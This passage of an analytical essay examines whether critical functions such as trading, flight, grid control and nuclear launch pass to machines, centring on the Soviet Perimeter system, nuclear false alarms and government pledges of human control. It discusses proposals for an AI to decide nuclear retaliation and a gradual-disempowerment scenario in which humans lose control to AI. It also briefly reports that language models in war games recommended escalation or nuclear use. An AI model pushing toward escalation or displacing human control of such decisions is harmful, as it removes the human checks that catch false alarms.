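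Perimeter was therefore slow by design, which Yarynich saw as its main benefit. He argued that a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if he died, and so would be less likely to launch because of a false alarm. The argument is plausible, but nobody knows whether any Soviet leader reasoned this way in a crisis.

### Did anyone have to press the button?

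Blair said in 1993 that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. That makes the team sound like technicians with no choice to make. But by 2007 he was calling the system semi-automatic.

The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the late arms race, gives the crew a larger role. A passage from the book that appears in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* describes duty officers in buried concrete globes and a "permission sanction" from higher authority. Hoffman said in a radio interview that three officers would have had to decide whether to launch the command rockets. He added that the Soviets had drawn up a fully automatic version and dropped it because they thought it was crazy.

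In Yarynich's account, people would also have made the final decision, but he was unsure what they would have done. Thompson (2009) interviewed him for the *Wired* article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* and asked whether any officer would simply follow the checklist and launch. Yarynich replied that he could not say whether he would have pushed the button himself.

In the early 1990s, former Soviet officials contradicted one another about whether the Perimeter system could launch missiles on its own. One general said it would launch all the missiles automatically once someone had activated it. Another said the military had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. A missile designer said that engineers had designed the sensors and the automatic launch, but that the chief of the General Staff had turned the design down. According to the blog Russian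 Defense Policy, some people say the sensors allowed Perimeter to act alone, while others say the sensors never became part of it.

Podvig's evidence is probably the best, because it includes Soviet documents as well as memories. The documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode. They would have turned it on during a period of threat and told the adversary about it to discourage a strike on the leadership. The idea did not win enough support, and according to the documents the command system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before a launch. Podvig adds that nobody outside knows how much freedom the crew had.

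Popular accounts often leave out the crew. In *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, published in *The Atlantic*, Andersen says that once the machine detected flashes and radioactivity over Moscow, all the remaining Soviet missiles would launch. A RAND report on accidental nuclear war more carefully describes a system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, which is true whether or not a crew makes the final choice.

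Perimeter is therefore a poor example of full delegation, at least in the Soviet period. Leaders had to switch it on, and most of the evidence suggests that officers in a bunker had to act before anything launched. But it removed many people from the launch stage. In the ordinary procedure, a crew at each launch centre could refuse or question an order. With Perimeter, three officers could launch missiles based across the country by radio. If those officers had only a checklist, dead telephone lines and a sensor reading, they would have had little basis for refusing, like an official who approves whatever a machine proposes.

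The system's current state is even less clear. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said in 2018 that Perimeter was working and had "even been improved", without explaining how.

Secrecy also undermined Dead Hand's purpose, since a threat of certain retaliation deters only an enemy who knows about it. A tribute to Yarynich in West Hawaii Today (2012) recalls that he thought keeping the system secret was "utter stupidity". Thompson reports that the United States built similar parts, including command rockets and sensors to detect nuclear explosions, but never combined them into an automatic retaliation system because it feared an accident.

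### What the false alarms show about human judgement

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. An exercise scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, found that none had detected anything, and judged within about six minutes that the alarm was false. By then fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had left without him.

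The next serious alarm came on 3 June 1980. Screens at the bomber and missile command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and then about 200. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's sensors again showed nothing, and the numbers on the screens kept changing in ways that made no sense. NORAD had been testing its communication lines by constantly sending attack messages that listed zero missiles, and a faulty chip had turned some of the zeros into twos. The same thing happened three days later. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes that accounts of these events differ in some details, and that Scott Sagan, who wrote a well-known study of nuclear accidents, did not have the documents that are now public.

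In both cases people stopped the error from spreading by checking independent sensors. A machine could make the same check, much as a reactor's protection system compares four readings. The two alarms are therefore at least as strong evidence for having separate sources of warning as for relying on human judgement.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is a better test. A satellite system that had entered service nine months earlier reported one American missile launch and then several more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had his crew check the equipment and software. They found no fault, but the satellite images did not confirm a launch. Petrov also reasoned that an American attack would not begin with a handful of missiles, that a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense autumn, and that the new system was unreliable. He reported the alarm as false. Investigators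 later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

Kania (2018) argues in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* that another officer might have trusted the computer, which could have led to nuclear war. Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger. The alarm seems to have reached the General Staff automatically, before Petrov gave his opinion, and there is no sign that anyone there prepared to act on it. At worst, the leaders would probably have sent the preliminary command and then waited for explosions, which would not have come. On this account, the Soviet procedure protected the world more than Petrov did, although his report helped.

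People also caught errors in less famous incidents. In January 1978 a commander showing a radar site in the Soviet Far East to a visiting party official ran a training program without telling his superiors. The program generated a false Chinese attack, and the alarm reached every higher command centre. The early-warning army's headquarters cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Staff at all but one recognised it as a mistake.

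These successes don't prove that people are reliable. If officers would wrongly accept a quarter of serious false alarms, they would still have a 42% chance of getting three in a row right (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). The sample is also biased, because a mistake that started a nuclear war might have left nobody to record it. Since no nuclear attack has ever set off these warning systems, we also can't tell from the record how often people would wrongly dismiss a real warning.

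Crises are the hardest test, and a simple formula shows why. If a warning system never misses an attack, the chance that an alarm is real is roughly

P = a / (a + f)

where a is the chance of an attack that week and f is the chance of a false alarm that week. With one false alarm a year, f is about 1/52. If the chance of an attack in a quiet week is 1 in 100,000, an alarm has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being real. If the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 10 during a crisis, the same alarm is 84% likely to be real. These figures are invented, but they explain how officers could dismiss alarms so confidently in the past. Podvig makes the same point without the arithmetic. Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis, so they distrusted a warning that came without one. During an actual crisis that reason for doubt would disappear, and an officer as sensible as Petrov might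 reach the opposite conclusion.

Kania also gives cases in which people trusted a machine too much. In 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because poorly prepared operators relied on it. Another case is the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down in 1988. This example is weaker than she suggests, because the US Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending.

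### Should a machine be able to order retaliation?

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both worked at institutions connected with the US Air Force, argued that the United States needed its own dead hand. Their case, as Andersen explains it, rests on how little time a president would have to respond to an attack. Early in the Cold War, radar gave an hour or more of warning of approaching bombers. Land-based missiles cut this to less than 30 minutes and submarine missiles to about 15, and new hypersonic missiles could halve it again. An enemy that believed it could destroy the American leadership before anyone gave an order might be tempted to try. Lowther and McGiffin wanted an AI that could make the launch decision fast enough to remove that temptation.

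A crisis game run by Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution suggests that some leaders might agree. She designed it in 2018, and it had been played 115 times by the time of Andersen's article. The players have included former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers. They must respond to an enemy that is considering a nuclear first strike and has a cyberweapon that may cut the president off from his forces. Some players gave launch authority to officers at the missile sites, much as Eisenhower had given it to his commanders. But in many games, Schneider said, players wanted to automate the launch completely.

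This evidence is worrying but limited. Andersen doesn't say how many games it happened in, and the players rarely said how the automation would work. They were also improvising under pressure in a short exercise. A real government would have to build and test such a system long before the crisis, when its officials would have time to object.

The main weakness in Lowther and McGiffin's case is the assumption that retaliation has to be fast. Andersen points out that some American forces, especially submarines, would probably survive a first strike. Soviet planners had reached a similar conclusion about their own weapons. In a document Podvig cites, they assumed that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If enough weapons would survive, a country can wait before retaliating and doesn't need a machine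 that decides in seconds. Perimeter is also an awkward precedent for their proposal, because its designers meant it to act after nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership, rather than on a warning.

An automatic system would also remove the delay in which people have caught false alarms. Michael Klare, a professor of peace and security studies, fears a "flash war", in which one country's AI misreads an event and prepares to strike, another country's AI responds, and each step provokes the next. Exchanges paused trading during the Flash Crash and cancelled the worst trades afterwards, but nobody could pause rival nuclear forces or undo a strike.

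John Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the idea soon after Lowther and McGiffin published it. He said he knew of no stronger supporter of military AI than himself, but called nuclear command "the one area I pause". Andersen thinks such resistance could weaken if AI performed well in ordinary warfare for a decade or more. A country that automated its launch decisions would also put pressure on its rivals to do the same.

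### What governments have promised

In the summer of 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), written after he retired, Shanahan points out that the paper didn't mention AI. He adds that the US State Department put the same promise into a draft declaration on military AI but removed it from the final version.

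Later commitments mention AI more often, but many cover less. The table compares five statements, using the wording collected in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| Statement | What people must control or do | Stages it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision | All five |
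| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Decision |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Positive actions in executing the president's decisions | Transmission and launch |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions, in all cases | All five |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | A decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons | Not specified |

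The 2026 American report shows that the policy survived a change of president. France's report referred to the 2022 promise. China said in a November 2025 policy paper that people must bear ultimate responsibility and that weapons must stay under human control. India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. The association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

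All of these promises are easy to make, because no government has announced a plan to let a machine decide, but they are much harder to interpret. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that governments have no shared definition of human control. One government might mean a human in the loop, and another a human on the loop. Russia supports human control in general but opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't define them.

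Even the broadest wording allows a lot of automation. An officer who reads an AI's summary of the satellite data is "involved" in informing the president, even though the AI selected what to include. A version of Perimeter with three officers and a checklist might also meet the standard, because people would perform the final act.

Other countries also could not easily check whether a state was keeping its promise. Inspectors can count missile silos, but Andersen notes that software needs no visible facilities. A government could also add an automatic mode to an existing command system and leave it switched off. Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026) that the nuclear states had no agreed rules or means of holding one another to account, and had not held sustained talks on putting the principle into practice. He proposes regular reports on the use of AI in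 nuclear operations, independent audits, and automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

### AI in warning and advice

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much AI nuclear command systems already contain. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems or its formal decision procedures. A year later, Kimball wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to do so that they could process more information faster. Policy may have changed in between, or the two writers may be counting different things. The head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up decisions but keep it subordinate to human authority.

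Su and colleagues identify three main uses of AI, some existing and some only possible: warning of attacks, finding and tracking targets, and supporting decisions. Better warning could give leaders more time to think. But nuclear crises have been rare, so developers have few real examples to teach a system what an attack looks like. Language models don't need such examples to produce advice, and in several studies and war games they recommended escalation or nuclear use. These simulations don't show how a government would use such advice.

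The pressure to use AI is probably greatest where leaders have the least time to decide. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near the country's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the government had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. That is too little time for leaders to hold a useful discussion. Pakistan could automate its assessment, or decide, as Soviet planners did, that it could wait for the missile to land.

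Faster assessment matters more if a country is prepared to launch on warning. Since 2020, Russia's nuclear doctrine has included reliable data about a missile launch among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Podvig doubts that this makes launch on warning Russia's preferred option, because the reasons Soviet planners had for waiting still apply. If he is wrong, the software that classifies data as reliable has much more influence than it had in 1983.

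AI could also influence a launch decision from outside the nuclear system. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, and many ordinary intelligence networks feed information into them. Shanahan worries that an analyst might use a language model for a routine assessment, others might build on the result, and a president might eventually act on it without knowing that AI had played a part. FirstEnergy's operators depended on their alarm software in a similar way. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, because there may be no time to ask in a crisis.

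## What the cases share and where they differ

None of the six functions passed to machines on a single date, so the table tracks one task in each. For the flight engineer's work, "half" means that half of US airline passenger departures had a two-person crew.

| Case and task | First routine use | Machines did half | Enabling rule | What people kept | Has anyone taken it back? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
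| Securities trading: matching share orders | 1977, in Toronto | About 2006–07, for NYSE-listed shares | Regulation NMS, 2005 | Choosing investments, setting limits, cancelling trades | Not for shares. The London Metal Exchange reopened its ring in 2021 |
| Flight deck: the flight engineer's work | Mid-1960s | After 1980 | FAA workload rule, 1965 | Two pilots, who make the decisions and take the blame | No |
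| Air traffic control: separating aircraft | Never | Never | None | Controllers choose the clearances | Nothing to take back |
| Electric grid: adjusting generators | Late 1920s | Date unknown | None | Planning, overriding, restoring power | Not this task. Ukrainian crews switched breakers by hand for months |
| Industrial plants: setting controllers' targets | 1959 | Date unknown | None | Overall goals, alarms, unusual conditions | Often, but one loop at a time |
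| Nuclear launch: deciding to launch | Never, as far as outsiders know | Never | None | The decision | Nothing to take back |

### How long it took machines to do half the work

Share matching is the only case with both intervals. Machines reached half of trading about 30 years after their first use in Toronto, but only one or two years after Regulation NMS. The halfway date is an inference from the timing of the NYSE's Hybrid Market, since the exchange still handled most trading in its listed shares at the start of 2005. The longer interval would be only six or seven years if counted from 2000, when the NYSE first offered automatic execution.

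For the flight engineer, the record shows only that both intervals were longer than about 15 years, because the FAA changed its rule in 1965 and jets with two-person cockpits still made only 42% of departures in 1980. Neither interval can be measured for the grid or industrial plants, because nobody seems to have recorded when machines passed the halfway point, and utilities and refineries automated without waiting for a rule. Air traffic control and nuclear launch had no halfway point.

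TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, took over a much smaller task than separating aircraft, but its dates are clearer. Piedmont's pilots first acted on it in 1987, the FAA issued its rule in 1989, and airlines had until the end of 1993 to comply. So it must have passed the halfway point within about six years of first use and four years of the rule.

Any pattern is tentative with so few intervals, but the two quick changes followed rules that pressured people who kept the old method. Regulation NMS stopped protecting slow quotes, and the TCAS rule set a deadline. The FAA's 1965 rule only allowed smaller crews, and airlines still had to negotiate with their pilots. Anyone who forecasts fast delegation to AI should probably say whether governments will require it or only permit it.

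### Five possible explanations

Yampolskiy argues that people hand over control because they can't react fast enough. This explains well how people and machines divide a function between them. Relays, reactor protection systems and TCAS act in seconds, and people handle much of what can wait. It doesn't explain as well which functions machines took over. People were fast enough at flying planes through hours of uneventful cruise and setting targets at refineries, but autopilots and computers took over these jobs too. Google let its AI control cooling directly because carrying out the AI's recommendations had become tedious. By contrast, national leaders might have only minutes to decide on a nuclear launch, yet no machine is known to decide for them. In 2025, Spain's operators were still connecting shunt reactors by hand, which proved too slow.

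Competition as a reason to automate fits trading best, because an exchange that kept people in the middle of each trade risked losing business to faster ones. Air traffic control is consistent with this, since AERA, the plan to automate separation, was not carried out, and the FAA had no rival and airlines would have received most of the benefit. Airlines and chemical companies faced a milder form of the same pressure because they had ordinary reasons to cut costs. The explanation fits the grid poorly, because automatic generation control spread as neighbouring utilities connected their networks to help one another.

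Nuclear launch fits this explanation least well, and it matters for Aschenbrenner's forecast that military rivalry will force countries to delegate. The Soviet Union and the United States were among the most intense rivals in history. Their rivalry produced Perimeter, which removed many people from the launch stage, but Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode and did not adopt it.

In five of the six cases, people handed control to a machine if frequent feedback let them find its errors, and kept control if it didn't. Automatic generation control makes adjustments every few seconds, so engineers can soon spot a badly tuned controller. Trading firms and refineries also get results quickly, and airlines can learn from thousands of flights a day. Nuclear warning systems lack this feedback because no attack has ever tested one, and people have kept control. The exception is separating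 aircraft, which controllers still do themselves even though they do it all day and could compare a program's proposals with their own. Reactor protection doesn't fit well either. Real emergencies are rare, yet regulators expect machines to respond to them, and designers rely on tests and spare sensors instead of experience. Even frequent feedback mainly reveals common errors. The high-frequency programs in the Flash Crash had been trading every day, but this hadn't revealed how they could behave in combination.

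A related explanation is that people delegate when a machine would do little harm by acting when it shouldn't. A needless reactor shutdown costs the owner money. A needless TCAS climb disrupts traffic, and pilots can usually disconnect an autopilot that turns the wrong way. MCAS was unusually dangerous partly because it could keep repeating its mistake. A needless missile launch could start a nuclear war. This explanation fits the cases better than the idea that people delegate when they can contain or undo any resulting harm. That idea fits exchanges, which can cancel trades, power grids, where crews can close a breaker, and missiles, which nobody can recall. It doesn't fit aviation, where machines do most of the flying even though nobody can undo a crash.

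In this narrower form, the explanation fits every case except aircraft separation. A wrong clearance would often leave time for a controller, a pilot or TCAS to catch it, so the explanation implies that the FAA would have been willing to delegate. However, the same six cases can't count as evidence for an explanation that was adjusted to fit them.

Organised resistance delayed some hand-overs but doesn't seem to have permanently stopped any. Pilots' unions kept a third person on some 737s for years. Dealers at the London Metal Exchange resisted more successfully, but they had customers on their side. In air traffic control, where resistance might have mattered most, the auditors blamed management and software. The officials and officers who opposed automatic launch did so because they feared the consequences, not because they expected to lose their jobs.

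Freeman (2021), in *Working-Class New York*, found a similar pattern among garment workers, printers, dockers and others from the mid-1950s to the late 1960s. Their unions had some success protecting members' jobs but less success preserving those jobs for the next generation. Some of his evidence concerns relocation rather than automation. In 1954 about 600 workers occupied the American Safety Razor plant in Brooklyn for two weeks, hoping to make the company put its promises to them in writing. The company moved to Virginia anyway and transferred only 18 production workers. In relocation, as in automation, current workers can bargain over the terms of their departure, but no one bargains on behalf of people who would otherwise have been hired later.

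### What followed accidents

Accidents usually led to more automation, tighter limits on it, or better information for the people supervising it. For example, utilities automated load shedding after the 1965 blackout and made their relays less sensitive after the 2003 blackout. The Three Mile Island accident led to better training and displays.

The grounding of the 737 MAX was the clearest case of automation being withdrawn, and it lasted about 20 months. The plane's MCAS flight-control software then returned with less authority. The FAA's decision in September 2026 to stop letting one pilot fly certain older Citation jets alone looks more permanent, but it brought back a second pilot without removing any automation.

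Regulators could ground the 737 MAX because airlines had other aircraft to fly, but nobody could have switched off every relay on the American grid in 2003 and kept the power on. The lack of withdrawals may therefore reflect a lack of alternatives more than good performance by the machines. It also reflects the choice of cases, because a machine that people abandoned after one bad accident would probably not have become part of a large modern system.

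### How much can six cases prove?

Suppose that every critical function has the same unknown chance of passing to machines, and that before looking at any cases we consider all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. After s hand-overs in n cases, the average estimate of that chance is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

A generous count, which leaves out nuclear launch but includes air traffic control because of TCAS, gives five hand-overs in six cases. The estimate is then 6/8, or 0.75, with a 90% interval from about 0.48 to 0.95. That range is consistent with societies delegating anywhere from half of their critical functions to nearly all of them.

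The count itself depends on what qualifies as a hand-over.

| What counts as a hand-over | Cases | Average estimate | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines do at least one stage without approval | 6 of 6 | 0.88 | 0.65 to 0.99 |
| Machines do a main task, or take priority in an emergency | 5 of 6 | 0.75 | 0.48 to 0.95 |
| Machines do a main task | 4 of 6 | 0.63 | 0.34 to 0.87 |
| Machines set the function's overall goals | 0 of 6 | 0.13 | 0.01 to 0.35 |

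The facts are the same in every row, but the average estimate ranges from 0.13 to 0.88 depending on the definition. The choice of definition therefore matters more here than the small number of cases. Two people who disagree about Yampolskiy's claim that we have "already surrendered" control may simply be using different definitions.

These intervals also assume a random sample, but the six cases were not chosen at random. They are all famous, which could bias the count in either direction. Trading is a well-known case largely because machines took it over, and nuclear launch largely because people kept the decision. In the sample, the odds that machines took over a function are 5 to 1. If a takeover made a function five times as likely to become a famous case, the odds among all critical functions would be even. If people's refusal to hand over control made a function more likely to become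 famous, the odds among all critical functions would be higher than 5 to 1. Functions with spectacular accidents are also more likely to become famous, so the sample probably exaggerates how often automation goes wrong.

The cases aren't independent either. The FAA both regulates the flight deck and runs air traffic control. Grids and plants use closely related control systems, and a nuclear power station belongs to both cases. Bainbridge drew on process plants and flight decks for the same argument. Six cases that influenced one another provide less information than six independent ones, so the true intervals should be wider.

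A single case can disprove a claim about what always happens. Perimeter shows that extreme rivalry and very short warning times don't always lead a state to automate its launch decision, and the flight engineer case shows that a well-organised union can lose. Six cases are too few to establish how common either outcome is.

### Telephone switching and lifts

Two other jobs provide a partial check. Machines took over both almost completely, and historians have studied them, but neither is a critical function in the sense used here.

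In early telephone systems, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, and Price (2019) reports that the first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. But Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) report in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, did not install its first dial telephones until 1919. Dial service reached 32% of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. If it grew evenly between those years, it reached half the system in about 1936, 17 years after AT&T's first installation and 44 years after the La Porte exchange opened. AT&T converted its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978.

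None of the five explanations predicts such a delay. Feedback was constant, and a wrong number did little harm. AT&T had money, skilled managers and its own equipment factory. It lacked competitors, but it still had a strong reason to automate. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so a city with 45,000 telephones has more than a billion. Each new subscriber made the operators' work harder, and AT&T worried about running out of suitable young women to hire. Its engineers expected automatic switching to cut the need for operators by 70 to 80%.

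Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the early delay to the many other activities that depended on the operator. She helped lost callers, timed calls and wrote the tickets for billing. AT&T had to change its telephones, directories, accounts and emergency service, and teach the public to dial. Callers asked for an exchange by name, so AT&T put letters beside the digits on the dial. The later delay had more to do with cost. In a small town with few possible connections, automatic equipment saved too little to pay for itself until the equipment improved or the town grew.

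This explanation also fits air traffic control, the case that the other explanations fit worst. Keeping aircraft apart depends on flight plans, radios, displays, pilots and neighbouring sectors, and the FAA tried to replace much of the equipment in one programme. AT&T automated one exchange at a time, using special switchboards that let manual and automatic equipment work together. Feigenbaum and Gross note that AT&T is one company and was a regulated monopoly, so its history doesn't prove that the FAA would have succeeded by going more slowly.

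At congressional hearings around 1940, people worried that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years". It was, but the change took nearly four decades. The operators' union sent representatives to argue against AT&T's executives but did not stop it. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross) finds that the harm fell mostly on women who were already operators. Ten years later they were more likely to be in lower-paid work or no longer working. Employment among later groups of young women did not fall overall, because other jobs grew.

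Lifts also took decades to lose their operators, although accounts differ on when the change began. *The Evolution of Elevators*, by Nichols, an engineer at the lift maker Otis, dates the first operatorless lift to 1950, in a Dallas office building. But Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* describes lifts that passengers operated themselves in apartment buildings of the 1920s. The first part of his history, in Elevator World, traces them back to private houses and small apartment buildings around the turn of the century. Nichols may mean the first fully automatic lift in a large, busy building.

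The early versions weren't good enough for such buildings. They answered one call at a time, stopped level with the floor only at low speeds, and relied on passengers to open and close the doors. By the mid-1920s Otis had solved the first two problems. Some owners compromised by using an operator during rush hours and push buttons for the rest of the day.

Passengers' fear seems to have mattered too. New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) describes people around 1900 who stepped into a lift, saw no operator and walked straight out. Unions appealed to that fear. In a 1953 press report collected by the Pessimists Archive, the president of a Chicago union with 4,000 members told tenants that operators prevented robberies and murders. The pilots' union later made a similar argument for the flight engineer. But strikes also showed owners the risk of depending on operators. According to New Hampshire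 Public Radio, a 1945 strike brought New York to a halt and cost the city $100 million in lost taxes.

Wages were probably the deciding factor. A 1963 news report reposted by Realtime1960s describes a plan to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts at the Empire State Building, dismiss 65 operators and recover the money within five years. That implies a saving of about $6,150 a year for each operator. Gray quotes a 1927 estimate of about $4,000 a year for four operators, or $1,000 each.

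New York's subway automated the lifts at five deep stations in the 1970s but kept attendants in them. The attendants no longer had to operate the lifts, but they still reassured passengers. The transit authority has tried several times to remove the last attendants and has backed down after protests from riders, politicians or the union.

Complete replacement like this is very rare. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) reports the economist James Bessen's finding that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, the lift operator. An occupation usually combines many tasks, so losing most of them to machines doesn't end it. This count makes near-complete delegation look unlikely as a general rule, although it covers ordinary jobs and technology from before recent AI.

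### Technologies that societies declined to use

All of these histories begin with a machine that somebody wanted to install. A fairer test would include valuable technologies that people turned down. The research group AI Impacts has collected some in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a search for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others.

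*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* compares three cases that AI Impacts has investigated. The largest is geoengineering, deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts puts the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1–10 billion, yet opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments. The second case is nuclear power, which many countries have restricted or given up. The third is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Drug companies did not use them to speed up the first covid vaccines.

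Some countries withdrew from nuclear power after major accidents, unlike in the cases described earlier. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists an Italian referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and Germany's decision to close its plants in 2011, the year of Fukushima. France kept developing its nuclear industry, so the accidents alone didn't determine the response. Italy and Germany could also get electricity from other sources, much as airlines could fly other aircraft while the 737 MAX was grounded.

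AI Impacts thinks social norms are especially powerful when regulators enforce them. Regulators are blamed if they approve something that goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well, so they may refuse technologies worth billions of dollars to other people. European regulators face a similar incentive in deciding whether to let one airline pilot fly alone during the cruise. They would be blamed for a crash, while airlines would keep any savings.

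The main weakness of this evidence is that the decision-makers may not have been tempted. AI Impacts acknowledges this and calls some of its conclusions very speculative. Society might have gained trillions of dollars from faster vaccines, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have. The FAA likewise had little to gain from AERA, so AERA's cancellation is weak evidence that institutions can resist automation when they stand to profit from it. Nuclear launch is better evidence, since a government that believed in automatic retaliation would itself have benefited from it.

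Adding these three refusals to the six cases would not give a meaningful rate either. AI Impacts went looking for refusals, while other well-known cases are famous because machines took over. The combined rate would mostly reflect how many cases of each kind had been collected.

The refusals suggest that a decision not to delegate can last because it prevents the experience that might reverse it. Opponents of geoengineering experiments object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but nobody can show that without experiments. Nuclear plants stopped getting cheaper partly because countries built fewer of them. Similarly, two-pilot jets could build up a safety record because the FAA let them start flying in the 1960s, but automated separation and solo cruising can't easily build one until a regulator lets them begin.

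## How far the precedents carry over to AI

People can accept the same history of automation and still disagree about whether AI will take over critical functions. Their disagreement is about whether AI is similar enough to an autopilot or a protective relay for the same thing to happen again.

### Opposing uses of the same history

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) mainly contrasts AI with past automation. Earlier machines made people more efficient or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. A calculator does a sum, but a person still has to know which sum to do. AI may become able to do both, which could leave people with no more complex work to move to. People could then lose power without any AI system seizing it, because companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies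 that didn't, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states.

Bainbridge worried that operators' skills would fade after automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to start losing the ability to take work back before it is automated, because once a job looks likely to be automated, firms have less reason to train people for it and people have less reason to learn it.

The *rentier state*, whose government lives on oil revenue or similar income instead of taxing its citizens' work, is a precedent for a government that lives on taxes from AI profits. Rentier governments depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them, and a government funded by AI profits might do the same. Norway counts against this argument, because it has large oil revenues and is still a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, which may be why it remained one.

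The six cases suggest that competition is a less reliable force than Kulveit and colleagues expect. Competition pushed the NYSE to automate, but Regulation NMS helped, and no nuclear rivalry is known to have produced a machine that decides to launch. Kulveit and colleagues can fairly answer that old cases can't refute them because AI differs from earlier machines in the respect that matters, but then those cases can't do much to support them either.

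Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to follow the old pattern of slow adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish inventing an AI method from turning it into products and getting people to use them. A method can be invented quickly and still take decades to come into wide use. Electric dynamos brought factories little measurable benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work.

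"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be especially slow where errors are costly. It cites a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models are harder to test. For example, Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew.

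Narayanan and Kapoor also reply to the argument from competition. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, and this stopped when regulation made them bear the costs. Caution seems to help self-driving car companies too, since Waymo has done better than Cruise, a more aggressive rival that lost its licence. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media turned out differently, partly because it is much harder to trace a harm to a recommendation algorithm than to a car.

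Narayanan and Kapoor's use of the Flash Crash is less convincing. They correctly cite it as a case where regulators put new curbs on automation, but machines had already taken over most share trading by then. They also exclude military AI, so their forecast doesn't cover nuclear launch. And they concede that if a person must approve every action, usually either the person approves actions without properly checking them or the system loses to a less safe competitor. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues say. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control in other ways, such as audits, monitoring and automatic limits, and they predict that more and more jobs will consist of this work.

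Even if people adopt AI slowly, they could still end up delegating almost everything to it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that adoption is slow in dangerous fields but thinks *AI as Normal Technology* still understates AI's impact.

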